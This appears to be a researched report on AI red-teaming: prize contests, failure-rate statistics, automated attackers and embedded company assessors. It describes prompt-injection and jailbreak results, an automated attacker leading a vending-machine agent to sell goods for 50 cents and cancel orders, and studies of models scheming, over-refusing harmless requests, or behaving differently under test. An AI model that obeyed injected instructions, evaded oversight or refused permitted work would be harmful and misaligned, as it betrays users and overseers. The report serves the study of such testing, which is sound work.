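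According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026 with the Indirect Prompt Injection Black challenge. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios were scheduled every week until November 2. The rules require a person to direct any AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

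### DEF CON in 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan also held a much smaller contest at DEF CON in August 2025. Attendees got the unlisted link from stickers and tried to break one anonymous model in four tiers of increasing difficulty. They could make unlimited attempts, but only by hand, so the share of people who reached the top tier would depend heavily on how much of the convention they were willing to spend on it. A panel of judges awarded four $250 prizes for qualities such as elegance, persuasion and brevity. These prizes suited the format better than a solve rate, because a judge can recognise an original idea without knowing how often it works.

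For Generative Red Team 3 that year, AI Village instead promised bounties for showing that a test of a model was incomplete or contained mistakes. It made the change because its organisers had discovered during the 2024 bounty that the evaluations behind a model card could also be wrong. AI Village also said that companies had found the results of the earlier events hard to use at scale. A corrected test is easier to use because a developer can run it on every new model.

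AI Village's *HalCTF* describes the village's main competition in August 2026, in which teams of up to five built autonomous agents to attack isolated computer targets, instead of typing prompts into a chatbot as in earlier competitions. All the agents used the same central service for their AI models, so nobody could win by buying more hardware. The results of such a contest depend on how well an AI system attacks and don't measure how well a guardrail resists attack, which was the aim of the village's 2023 contest.

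Beginners could enter a second competition, in which small AI models played *Pokémon*. AI Village's programme also includes 34 research posters. One, on improving red-teaming reports, was by Jessica Ji and Colin Shea-Blymyer, who had won the 2024 prize for the report on invented laws.

### What prizes reward

In 2023, a point system encouraged people to repeat known tricks, and cash prizes can do the same. The 2025 agent challenge rewarded participants for the number of successful attacks, speed, and being first to break a target, so anyone who found an attack that worked in several scenarios had good reason to reuse it everywhere.

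In the later contest on indirect prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that between them worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. They removed exact duplicates but still counted an attack with a single changed word as new, so the 8,648 successes represent far fewer ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar problem with automated tools. Training a model on the larger of two collections of attacks left it easier to hijack in three of four tests.

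By contrast, Anthropic's test paid twice as much for one jailbreak that passed every level as for several separate ones. Participants who wanted the larger prize had to look for a general weakness and might produce very few successes. Two contests on the same model could therefore have very different success rates if one paid for quantity and the other for generality.

Prizes can also draw attention to overblocking. For the 2025 agent challenge, Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* page listed awards of $500 each for the 20 participants who found the most cases of a model refusing something harmless. The cases had to be meaningfully different, which discourages the kind of repetition found in the successful attacks. But these awards made up only $10,000 of the $171,800 in prizes (about 6 percent), so participants had much more reason to look for harmful behaviour.

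Another $5,000 went to newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 people to make their first successful attack. The ten participants with the most successes could get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped judge the contest. Rewards like these affect success rates because they change who enters and how long they stay.

### Practice and drop-out

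Participants get better during a contest, so a model added late faces more skilled attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the organisers added the model after participants had spent weeks refining their attacks.

Success rates don't always rise with practice. In the contest on indirect prompt injection, successes against each model increased roughly in proportion to attempts. For a few models, they rose more steeply after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone found a working attack that they or others kept using. A rate could also stay steady because two changes cancel out, such as experienced players improving while beginners join.

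Drop-out usually raises a solve rate because the people who leave tend to be those who are failing. In the HackerOne contest, 47 of the 217 active players never opened the last task, and all of them had solved fewer than ten of the others. Excluding them raises the success rate on that task from 34 to 44 percent. Solve times can mislead in the same way. Among players who solved at least one task, the median time to solve a first task after opening one was about 19 minutes. Measured from the start of the contest, the median was 13.6 hours, mainly because many people didn't begin straight away.

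Over several years, people drop out of the community as a whole. Fredrikson told Kahn that AI companies have made their models much more robust since 2024, and that attacking an agent now takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. As a result, fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. About 15,000 people still belong to the Arena's chat group, but Fredrikson said this had taken a lot of work. If success rates fall in future rounds, the cause could plausibly be stronger models or a weaker or smaller group of attackers, and the rate alone can't distinguish between them.

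The results of Hack The Box's 2026 hacking competition, which did not test guardrails, were also hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, compared with 26 hours two years earlier. Many teams now used AI, but the number and mix of tasks and the participants could also have affected the time, so the organisers could not identify a single cause.

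### Why the contests cannot be ranked

The solve rates from these contests don't show which system was safest, because they measure different things. HackerOne's 34 percent is the share of players who solved its last task, Gray Swan's 3.2 percent is the share of attempts that succeeded against its agents, and the figure of about 1 percent for Anthropic's classifiers divides teams by individuals. The failures also differed. HackerOne's task involved handing over fictional performance reviews, Gray Swan's involved secretly taking a harmful action, and Anthropic's involved answering eight questions about weapons.

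Even if contests reported results in the same unit, those results would not necessarily be comparable. Notes on the 2025 convention (Bozdemir, in *DEF CON 33*) summarise a talk by Georgetown University researchers, who listed choices that can make two red-teaming exercises produce different results, including the testers' skill and access, the time and money available, the version of the model, its guardrails and the definition of success. The notes also report that Anthropic entered Claude in several ordinary hacking contests, and that it finished in the top 3 percent of one but failed to score in two others because their tasks were much harder.

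Success rates from research outside contests don't fit into such a table any better. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) found that literary form alone can weaken refusals, with an average success rate of 62 percent across 25 models. This doesn't show whether models released since then have the same weakness.

Comparisons within a single contest are much safer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, argues through its parent agency, NIST, that competitions are "a unique way to assess how secure today's AI systems are" under attack. The contest on indirect prompt injection supports this better than most. Its organisers showed each participant the models under random names and in a different order, so that a famous name or first place in the list would not attract extra attacks. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.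 Differences in attackers' effort alone therefore cannot easily explain the gap in attack success rates between Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on nearly every model, so that the comparison would not depend on who had attacked which model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5 percent of them and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL against 53 percent. The ranking broadly matched the contest's, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest model by a wide margin, was no longer last. Most of the attacks in the set had originally succeeded against weaker models and seldom worked on stronger ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude, however, succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. A set made up only of attacks like those would have given every model a much worse score.

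## How informal testing compares with formal red-teaming

Most formal red-teaming takes place before a model's release, and the developer decides which harms to look for, who looks for them and what the testers are allowed to see. Artists and contestants usually reach the model after release, and artists make these decisions differently or don't get to make them.

### How a formal exercise works

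A formal exercise begins with a threat model, which CSET defines as a description of the AI system, its relevant weaknesses and the contexts in which they might arise, including the people involved. One example is an image editor that produces intimate pictures of a real person, without their consent, when a malicious user asks for them. The threat model determines what the testers may try and what counts as a failure. For this editor, a nude picture of the user's neighbour would be a failure, even though a very similar picture of an invented person might be acceptable.

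Harm doesn't require an attacker. In another of CSET's examples, a general chatbot gives false legal information to users with no legal training, who may act on it and face fines. Shea-Blymyer documented a similar flaw in 2024.

The developer then chooses the testers. The teams in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 were hand-picked experts, crowds or other language models. For the image editor, an expert might be someone who works with victims of image abuse and knows what abusers ask for. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release, while crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

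Most testers, including experts, send prompts through an interface much like a customer's, but developers sometimes give experts a version of the model without guardrails. After a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, CSET suggested that any test of guardrails should perhaps include such a version for comparison. Suppose testers get a forbidden picture in 2 of 100 attempts. If the unguarded model produces one in 80 of 100, the guardrails are stopping nearly all of them. If it produces one in 3 of 100, the model rarely draws such pictures anyway, and testers learn little about the guardrails. An artist using a commercial generator can't make this comparison because they see only the guarded model's results.

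Microsoft's AI red team first looked for traditional security weaknesses and ways to fool classifiers. Its scope grew as models gained vision, audio and access to outside tools. After testing 100 generative AI products, the team concluded that testers should start from what a system can do and where people will use it, since the same model may be harmless in a writing aid and risky in a hospital. It also concluded that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which helps explain why people with no special access can find real weaknesses.

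CSET observes that most red-teaming exercises examine one model in isolation. An app that exchanges data with a search engine can fail in ways that never appear when testers prompt the model alone. Similarly, OLMo's filter was weaker at DEF CON than in its published tests.

The choice of software also limits the testers. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which could run tests directly. Some send a fixed list of prompts, which is convenient but can't adapt to the answers. Others, such as the Inspect framework used in the 2024 bounty, allow almost any test but require the team to supply data and write code. More than half of the tools used AI to score the answers. None had built-in support for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the AI scores were. This would be a serious gap for the image editor, because a program can't tell from a picture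 alone whether the face belongs to a real person who objects.

The last steps are the report, the fix and the retest. A developer that reruns only the original attacks may approve a fix that recognises only their exact wording, so a good retest includes new variants, as well as harmless requests to check for overblocking. It also needs a fixed point of comparison. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the model's July 2026 system card. It looked for strategic deception, sabotage and "scheming", which means covertly pursuing a goal the developers don't share. Its *Scheming research* describes comparing the model with recent OpenAI models and with versions from before its release. Artists can compare released models, as Salvaggio did, but they can't test unreleased versions to find out when a behaviour appeared.

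### One term for different practices

The steps above describe a well-run exercise, but Feffer and colleagues found much less consistency in the six they reviewed. These were tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two early versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. Some had a single round, while others used each round to decide what to test next. One of Anthropic's exercises focused on national security, but broad targets such as "harmful" behaviour were more common. Some early work called red-teaming was really open-ended exploration of what a model could do.

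Reporting was just as uneven. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour from only three exercises, and released the full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, from only one of those. None gave the full cost. When developers described fixes, outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal team may never recommend this because its employer wants to release the product, while an outside team may recommend it but lack the power to stop the release. However, their search may have missed such cases, because they relied on news stories and public reports, and a company that abandoned a model after a bad result would have had little reason to publicise it.

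Feffer and colleagues also classified 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. Sixty-nine dealt only with "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what is harmful, such as hate speech or pictures with blood in them. Nineteen dealt only with "consentive" risks, such as leaking private data, which they consider unacceptable in any context. Another 14 covered both, and two covered neither. The distinction is a little too neat, since people also argue about which data are private. But it explains why success rates from different exercises are hard to reconcile, since graders who disagree about what counts as hate speech will also disagree about how often a model produces it. Feffer and colleagues add that efforts to reduce disputed harms have made some models refuse harmless requests, including one about buying a can of Coke.

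"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concludes that companies may find red-teaming useful in private, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". It proposes questions that organisers should answer in writing: which version of the model they tested, why they chose these testers, how much risk they would accept, and who is responsible for the fix. Few artists could say who is responsible for the fix, and neither could the organisers of some formal exercises.

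The six exercises date from the early years of generative AI, but participants in CSET's workshop at the end of 2024 agreed that there were still no best practices for red-teaming. They also noticed that people hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe, when it means only that somebody will look for problems.

### Fixes that followed tests

Red-teaming can be useful even when it is practised inconsistently. Feffer and colleagues found that every exercise they examined revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Unlike a benchmark, whose questions are written in advance, a person can follow up a strange answer with a better question.

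A formal exercise also delivers its findings to someone who can act on them. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with the government testing centre CAISI to find and fix security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI called the work a preliminary step. An outsider might have found the same weaknesses, but would have had to persuade the company to read the report and could not have checked the fix before it reached users.

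CSET argues that red-teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". That is true of the test by itself, and it is the main reason to be suspicious of a developer that advertises how many red-teamers it hired without describing what it changed afterwards. But developers now use successful attacks directly in training, which has made measuring security less distinct from improving it.

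### Automated attackers

OpenAI trained a model to attack other models. *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes the process as self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models train at the same time on a wide range of simulated situations, such as an agent reading a web page that an outsider has tampered with. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn one when they resist and still complete the user's task, which discourages them from refusing everything to stay safe. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find different attacks.

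OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a copy of Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, using scenarios it had not been trained on. Against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers.

The 84 percent result is impressive, but it measures persistence as well as skill, because a scenario counts as broken after one success. If all the scenarios were equally weak and attempts were independent, an attacker no better than the humans could reach 84 percent by making about 13 times as many attempts, because 1 − 0.87¹³ ≈ 0.84. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts on either side. Whether the result comes from persistence or skill hardly matters to a company that wants to find weaknesses before release, because both are useful for that, but it matters a good deal when judging whether people still have something to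 contribute.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new type of attack that worked at least 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1. It worked less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in wrongful refusals. OpenAI ran the direct injection test on situations held back from training, so the model had not just memorised answers. However, it had trained against the same attacker, and a person with a different style of attack could succeed more often.

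GPT-Red also worked outside simulations, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a replica before attacking the real one. It got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

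Other automated systems aim to save labour. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, then selects attacks, runs them, scores the answers and writes a report. They say that this reduces weeks of work to hours, and report a success rate of about 85 percent against Meta's Llama Scout without any code written by a person. All three work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the tool. The high success rate may also owe as much to weaknesses in the one model tested as to the agent's ability. The agent draws on a catalogue of more than 45 known attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt. It should be much better than a person at trying every combination, but hobbyists invented some of the early attacks in collections like this one.

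### What people still add

According to CSET's review of red-teaming tools, generative AI "struggle[s] with creativity", which good red-teaming requires. GPT-Red's new type of attack suggests that this is no longer generally true. Many human testers aren't very inventive either, as the recycled tricks in the prize contests showed.

A better argument for human testers is that they can change what counts as a failure. Each of GPT-Red's training situations came with a threat model that specified what the attacker could control and what it had to achieve. The attacker could be original only within those terms. No one had set a target for the painter who asked DALL·E 3 for "intimacy". None of his 19 pictures broke a rule, but he noticed that same-sex couples were missing. At DEF CON, Carlos Moreno similarly noticed what the chatbot had left out about William H. Murray. An automated attacker would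 have passed over both results, because neither matched a preset definition of failure.

A developer could add these definitions once it knew about them, and a language model could probably suggest many more. People might then be needed mainly to decide which suggestions deserve attention. OpenAI plans to keep human and third-party red-teaming alongside automated testing. It says it is automating because human exercises are slow and can't produce enough attacks, or varied enough ones, to train models on.

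### Can it fail, and how often?

Much of the disagreement about informal testing comes from treating two questions as one. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of tries, and the tries are independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 tries is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

If a model fails on 1 percent of tries, an artist who makes 300 independent tries has about a 95 percent chance of finding the failure, compared with 63 percent for 100 tries and under 10 percent for ten. One genuine failure is enough to show that this version of the model can fail, however many tries it took.

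Estimating how often the model fails is harder. If the artist reports exactly one failure in 300 tries, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.01 to 1.8 percent, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower end. With three failures, the average number for this model, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, still a factor of about 14. To estimate a rate of 1 percent to within a quarter of a percentage point, a tester would need around 6,000 tries, which is easy to automate but very tedious to do by hand.

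When a tester stops also affects the measured failure rate. Many people stop at the first failure. If they then divide one failure by the number of tries, they will overstate the rate on average, because some will be lucky on the third or fourth try and report 33 or 25 percent. For a true rate of 1 percent, such reports would average about 4.7 percent. A formal test avoids this problem by fixing the number of tries in advance. Artists can do the same, though it is tedious.

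A run of tries that finds no failures, like the 580 at DEF CON, only sets an upper limit on the model's failure rate. After 300 independent tries, that limit is about 1 percent. CSET said after its workshop that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Even at GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 0.05 percent, an attacker would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success after about 6,000 independent tries. One participant in Adversarial Nibbler typed more prompts than that by hand, about 7,000.

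All these figures depend on the tries being independent. If 1 percent of prompts always made the model fail and the rest never did, someone who sent one random prompt 300 times would have a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure. Someone who sent 300 random prompts once each would have a 95 percent chance. Both make 300 tries, so the difference comes from the variety of prompts. This is the best statistical argument for testing by people with different habits and interests. It is equally an argument for automated tools that produce varied prompts, provided that the prompts differ by more than a word here and there.

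### Assessors inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work in their offices. The announcements followed incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions, including an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside a company before release, and that risk depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

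This applies more strongly to artists and contestants, who start even later and see even less. However skilled they are at prompting, they can't use it to learn whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model.

Under an arrangement that Anthropic announced on October 15, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in certain narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious users or competitors if it became public, so the company shows it to assessors who can publish their conclusions.

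The first results come from METR, whose staff had been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their report, which drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Nobody could have worked this out by prompting Claude. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust.

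OpenAI's programme is narrower. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

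Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot beginning in early December. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and can use at least one internal-only model. They can also examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour and many transcripts from earlier training. Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In return, OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions of non-public information, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

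NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from critics, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

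Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). (Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.) The choice of what to assess matters too. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a research centre on AI governance, recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls on them and the alignment of models. These are sensible priorities for preventing a catastrophe, but an assessor who follows them at OpenAI could miss that its image generator refuses to depict a sphinx with bare breasts.

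An artist can publish every picture but may not know what caused it, while an assessor may know exactly what caused a failure but be unable to publish the proof.

### Five kinds of testing side by side

The table describes typical cases, and there are exceptions to nearly every cell.

| | Artworks | Contests | Bounties | Internal teams | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public product or open model | Organisers' interface, sometimes with models unnamed | Organisers' system and its documentation | Early versions, sometimes without guardrails | Whatever the operator connects |
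| Novelty | High: the artist chooses the question | Mixed: prizes often favour known tricks | Fairly high if rules reject repeats | Depends on who is on the team | High for attacks, low for goals |
| Coverage | One behaviour at a time | Many people on set tasks | The claims or harms in the rules | The risks the developer ranks highest | Very wide within set scenarios |
| Repeatability | Low unless the artist publishes settings | Moderate if prompts are released | Good if reports need repeated trials | Good inside the company | High |
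| Statistics | Rarely a count of attempts | Large counts with awkward denominators | Rates for prompts the tester chose | Often unpublished | Large samples, but automatic scoring |
| Follow-up | None assured | Often slow | A judge must respond | Direct route to the people who fix it | Can go straight into training |

Liu and Kühr's loops, for instance, are more repeatable than most contest results. The prizes in Anthropic's 2025 test also gave participants good reason to look for something new. The column for internal teams is the hardest to verify because outsiders rely mainly on what the companies publish about those teams.

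Feffer and colleagues noted that none of the six exercises they studied had given a crowd open-ended instructions, plenty of time and experts to evaluate its findings. Salvaggio made similar suggestions after DEF CON. The five-week workshop with queer artists came closer to this combination than any of the contests. Participants had time and freedom, and the researchers logged every prompt, but the developer was not involved.

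If it had been, the painter's question about intimacy could have moved from informal testing to formal red-teaming. An internal team could write 50 neutral prompts about couples, run each 200 times on the current model and on its successor, and have people label a random sample of the 10,000 pictures from each model. That would replace "none in 19" with a rate that has a known margin of error, and show whether the new version had changed it. The team would also need to choose a target rate. That choice can't be made from statistics alone, and the painter, whose pictures raised the question, would have a reasonable claim to take part in it.

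## Who benefits, and what protects the people who test

The 2023 contest at DEF CON produced thousands of test conversations, but very few participants won a prize. Whether that was fair depends on what the other participants got out of it and what the companies did with the results. Someone who tests a model without an invitation may get nothing, and risks losing an account or being sued.

### Salvaggio's objection to free testing

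ARRG!'s notes for its talk at the event, published in Cybernetic Forests, list "free labor in support of AI companies" among the subjects the group wanted to raise. A few days later, Salvaggio wrote in *Cultural Red Teaming*, also in Cybernetic Forests, that the contest could, "uncharitably, feel like an unpaid product testing focus group". He blamed the companies, whose own red teams were small, not the volunteers who ran the event.

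In an ordinary red team, he argues, both sides gain when somebody finds a weakness. He thought the companies at DEF CON gained much more than the public. They had released systems that spread misinformation and stereotypes, and now wanted the people those systems harm to help fix them. If nobody helps, the harm continues and the companies lose little. He compares the companies to firms that spill oil and leave the people on the coast to clean it up.

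Companies do sometimes pay for their chatbots' mistakes. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable because its chatbot had misinformed a bereaved customer about refunds. But that customer had a receipt and a specific loss, which people stereotyped by an image generator usually lack, so Salvaggio's point holds better for stereotyping.

Salvaggio asks, "security, but for whom and from what?" His distinction between models as targets and as causes of harm also affects what needs repair. A patch may stop strangers from tricking a model into revealing a credit card number, but it doesn't change whose work the model was trained on or how much energy it uses.

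The terms of the contest bothered him too. The companies had joined voluntarily and could withdraw if anything "got too weird". He suspected this had influenced the design of the game, which he thought rewarded known attacks.

Taking part might also look like approval. ARRG!'s screens were the first thing visitors saw in the contest room, and its members wondered whether they were endorsing the event. Salvaggio rejects the idea that turning up means agreeing. The organisers invited the group knowing it would criticise the contest, and the group reached many people who had never typed a prompt. This is a good answer for artists with their own booth, but it works less well for ordinary players, because a company can count them as satisfied members of the public whatever they think.

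Even so, Salvaggio concluded that the work was worth doing: "we do have to, because they aren't". He hoped the contest would be a first step towards public accountability, but feared it would be used as an excuse for doing nothing more.

Unpaid testing can be a fair deal for the tester. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, writes in DEF CON Franklin's *Hackers' Almanack* that hackers often do for fun what a consultant would charge tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for. Most early jailbreakers were also enjoying themselves. A hobbyist chooses the target, stops when it gets boring and can show the result to anyone. The objection to unpaid testing is much stronger when the company decides these things.

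### What participants learn, and what they aren't told

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events, including the 2023 contest. Singh and colleagues work at Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that helped host the contest, so they were not entirely outside observers.

Singh and colleagues mainly criticize companies for inviting the public to evaluate a system only after building it. By then, participants can report a bad answer but can't question whether the product should exist or what it should be for. Singh and colleagues compare this with flagging posts on social media, which turns a complicated concern into a label in a dataset. They expect developers to reply that models are always in development and that today's prompts will help train the next one. That may be true, but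 the public still has no say in what the next model is for.

They are more positive about the events as education. One organiser said participants discovered that they could make a model say anything and concluded, "maybe I shouldn't trust it". A student reported that many of her peers planned to go back to college and work on generative AI. But a participant at an event in Greenwood, Tulsa, thought it had overwhelmed beginners, and compared it to giving "caviar to a baby". These are impressions from people who organised or chose to attend such events, and nobody tested whether participants were any better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes a month later.

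Zuri, a community college student at DEF CON, thought that a more varied group of testers could make AI fairer, but she worried that the companies were "just harvesting data" from people who didn't realise how valuable it was.

Even paid testers often don't learn what happened to their findings. David, who took part in a red-teaming exercise, heard that the developers might use his team's prompts to update the safety filters, and thought that the content policy might change as well. He never found out whether either happened. Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told consultants what they had fixed. Telling them would be one of the easiest improvements to make, since the company already has their addresses and need only send a message.

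### The Sora protest

On November 26, 2024, a group of artists, in protest, let the public use Sora, a video generator that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had offered about 300 artists early access. The group put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could use that access to make videos. Jake Elwes, one of the artists, writes in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024) that visitors made 217 videos before OpenAI cut the connection three hours later.

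In an open letter to "corporate AI overlords", the artists wrote that OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" but was using them to advertise Sora as a tool for artists. Hundreds of people were testing Sora without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. OpenAI would choose a few of them through a competition and screen their films. The artists also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it.

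The protesting artists did not oppose AI in art, and they recommended several open-source video generators. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*, more than 600 artists signed the letter. If only about 300 had access to Sora, at least half of the signers were supporters, not testers.

OpenAI paused access for everyone in the programme. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, quotes the company's reply that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". OpenAI said it had given the artists free access and would continue to support them through grants and events. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company added that they only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details. Goldman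 points out that the leak was far less serious than a leak of the model's code and weights would have been, because OpenAI could cut off access.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody had to take part, but OpenAI also said that hundreds of artists had helped it prioritise new features and safeguards, so their work clearly had some value to the company. People can disagree about whether free access was enough in return, and some of the 300 may well have been happy with it.

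The approval rule is harder to defend. Companies have good reasons to keep an unreleased product confidential, and formal red-teamers often accept similar limits. But an artist who can publish only what the developer approves can't warn the public about a failure, and the public sees only the flattering results. The artists gave up their access to Sora in order to make public the terms on which people were testing it. Their protest revealed those terms but very little about how Sora fails.

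### The risks of testing without an invitation

The Sora artists at least had permission to use the model. An uninvited tester usually has an ordinary account and is bound by its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. The companies wrote these terms to deter misuse, but the same terms apply to someone who wants to expose a weakness.

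Companies usually penalize testers by suspending their accounts. Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the proposal, helped show that Midjourney had what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard if the company has also blocked the tester's credit card and email address.

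Longpre and colleagues also know of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how common suspensions are. They say some researchers choose milder subjects, or text instead of pictures, to stay out of trouble. If researchers do this, published tests will understate the worst failures. But the evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had decided to do the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely.

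Two American laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. It isn't clear whether a jailbreak does this, since the tester has an account and only types text. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting round technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are crimes. As an example of how a company might use such arguments, Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's allegation, when the *New York Times* sued it, that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

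A tester can avoid most of these problems by downloading an open model and running it at home, as Briz and Liu and Kühr did with Stable Diffusion. But this reveals nothing about the guardrails of the commercial services most people use.

### A promise not to sue

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows its published rules. The rules would typically require testers to report weaknesses promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these testers' accounts, let them appeal if it did, and restore any account suspended by mistake.

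Someone looking for dangerous instructions could claim to be a researcher, so the proposal bases protection on what people did. Anyone who breaks the law or the rules loses protection, and companies can keep enforcing their policies against everyone else. But a moderation system has to decide within seconds, before there is any conduct to review. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities and nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, with the appeal as an alternative.

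That would help a doctoral student more than an artist with no institution. The definition of good faith may also cause artists trouble. The US Department of Justice's version requires that people use the results "primarily to promote security or safety", and the proposal extends it from security to unwanted behaviour in general. Salvaggio made *Sensual Noise* as art, and what it revealed about a filter was partly a by-product. A hostile company could say that the work was never meant to make anything safer, though a sympathetic one could accept it as research.

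In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that these terms give little protection to critics, who need it most when the company is annoyed with them.

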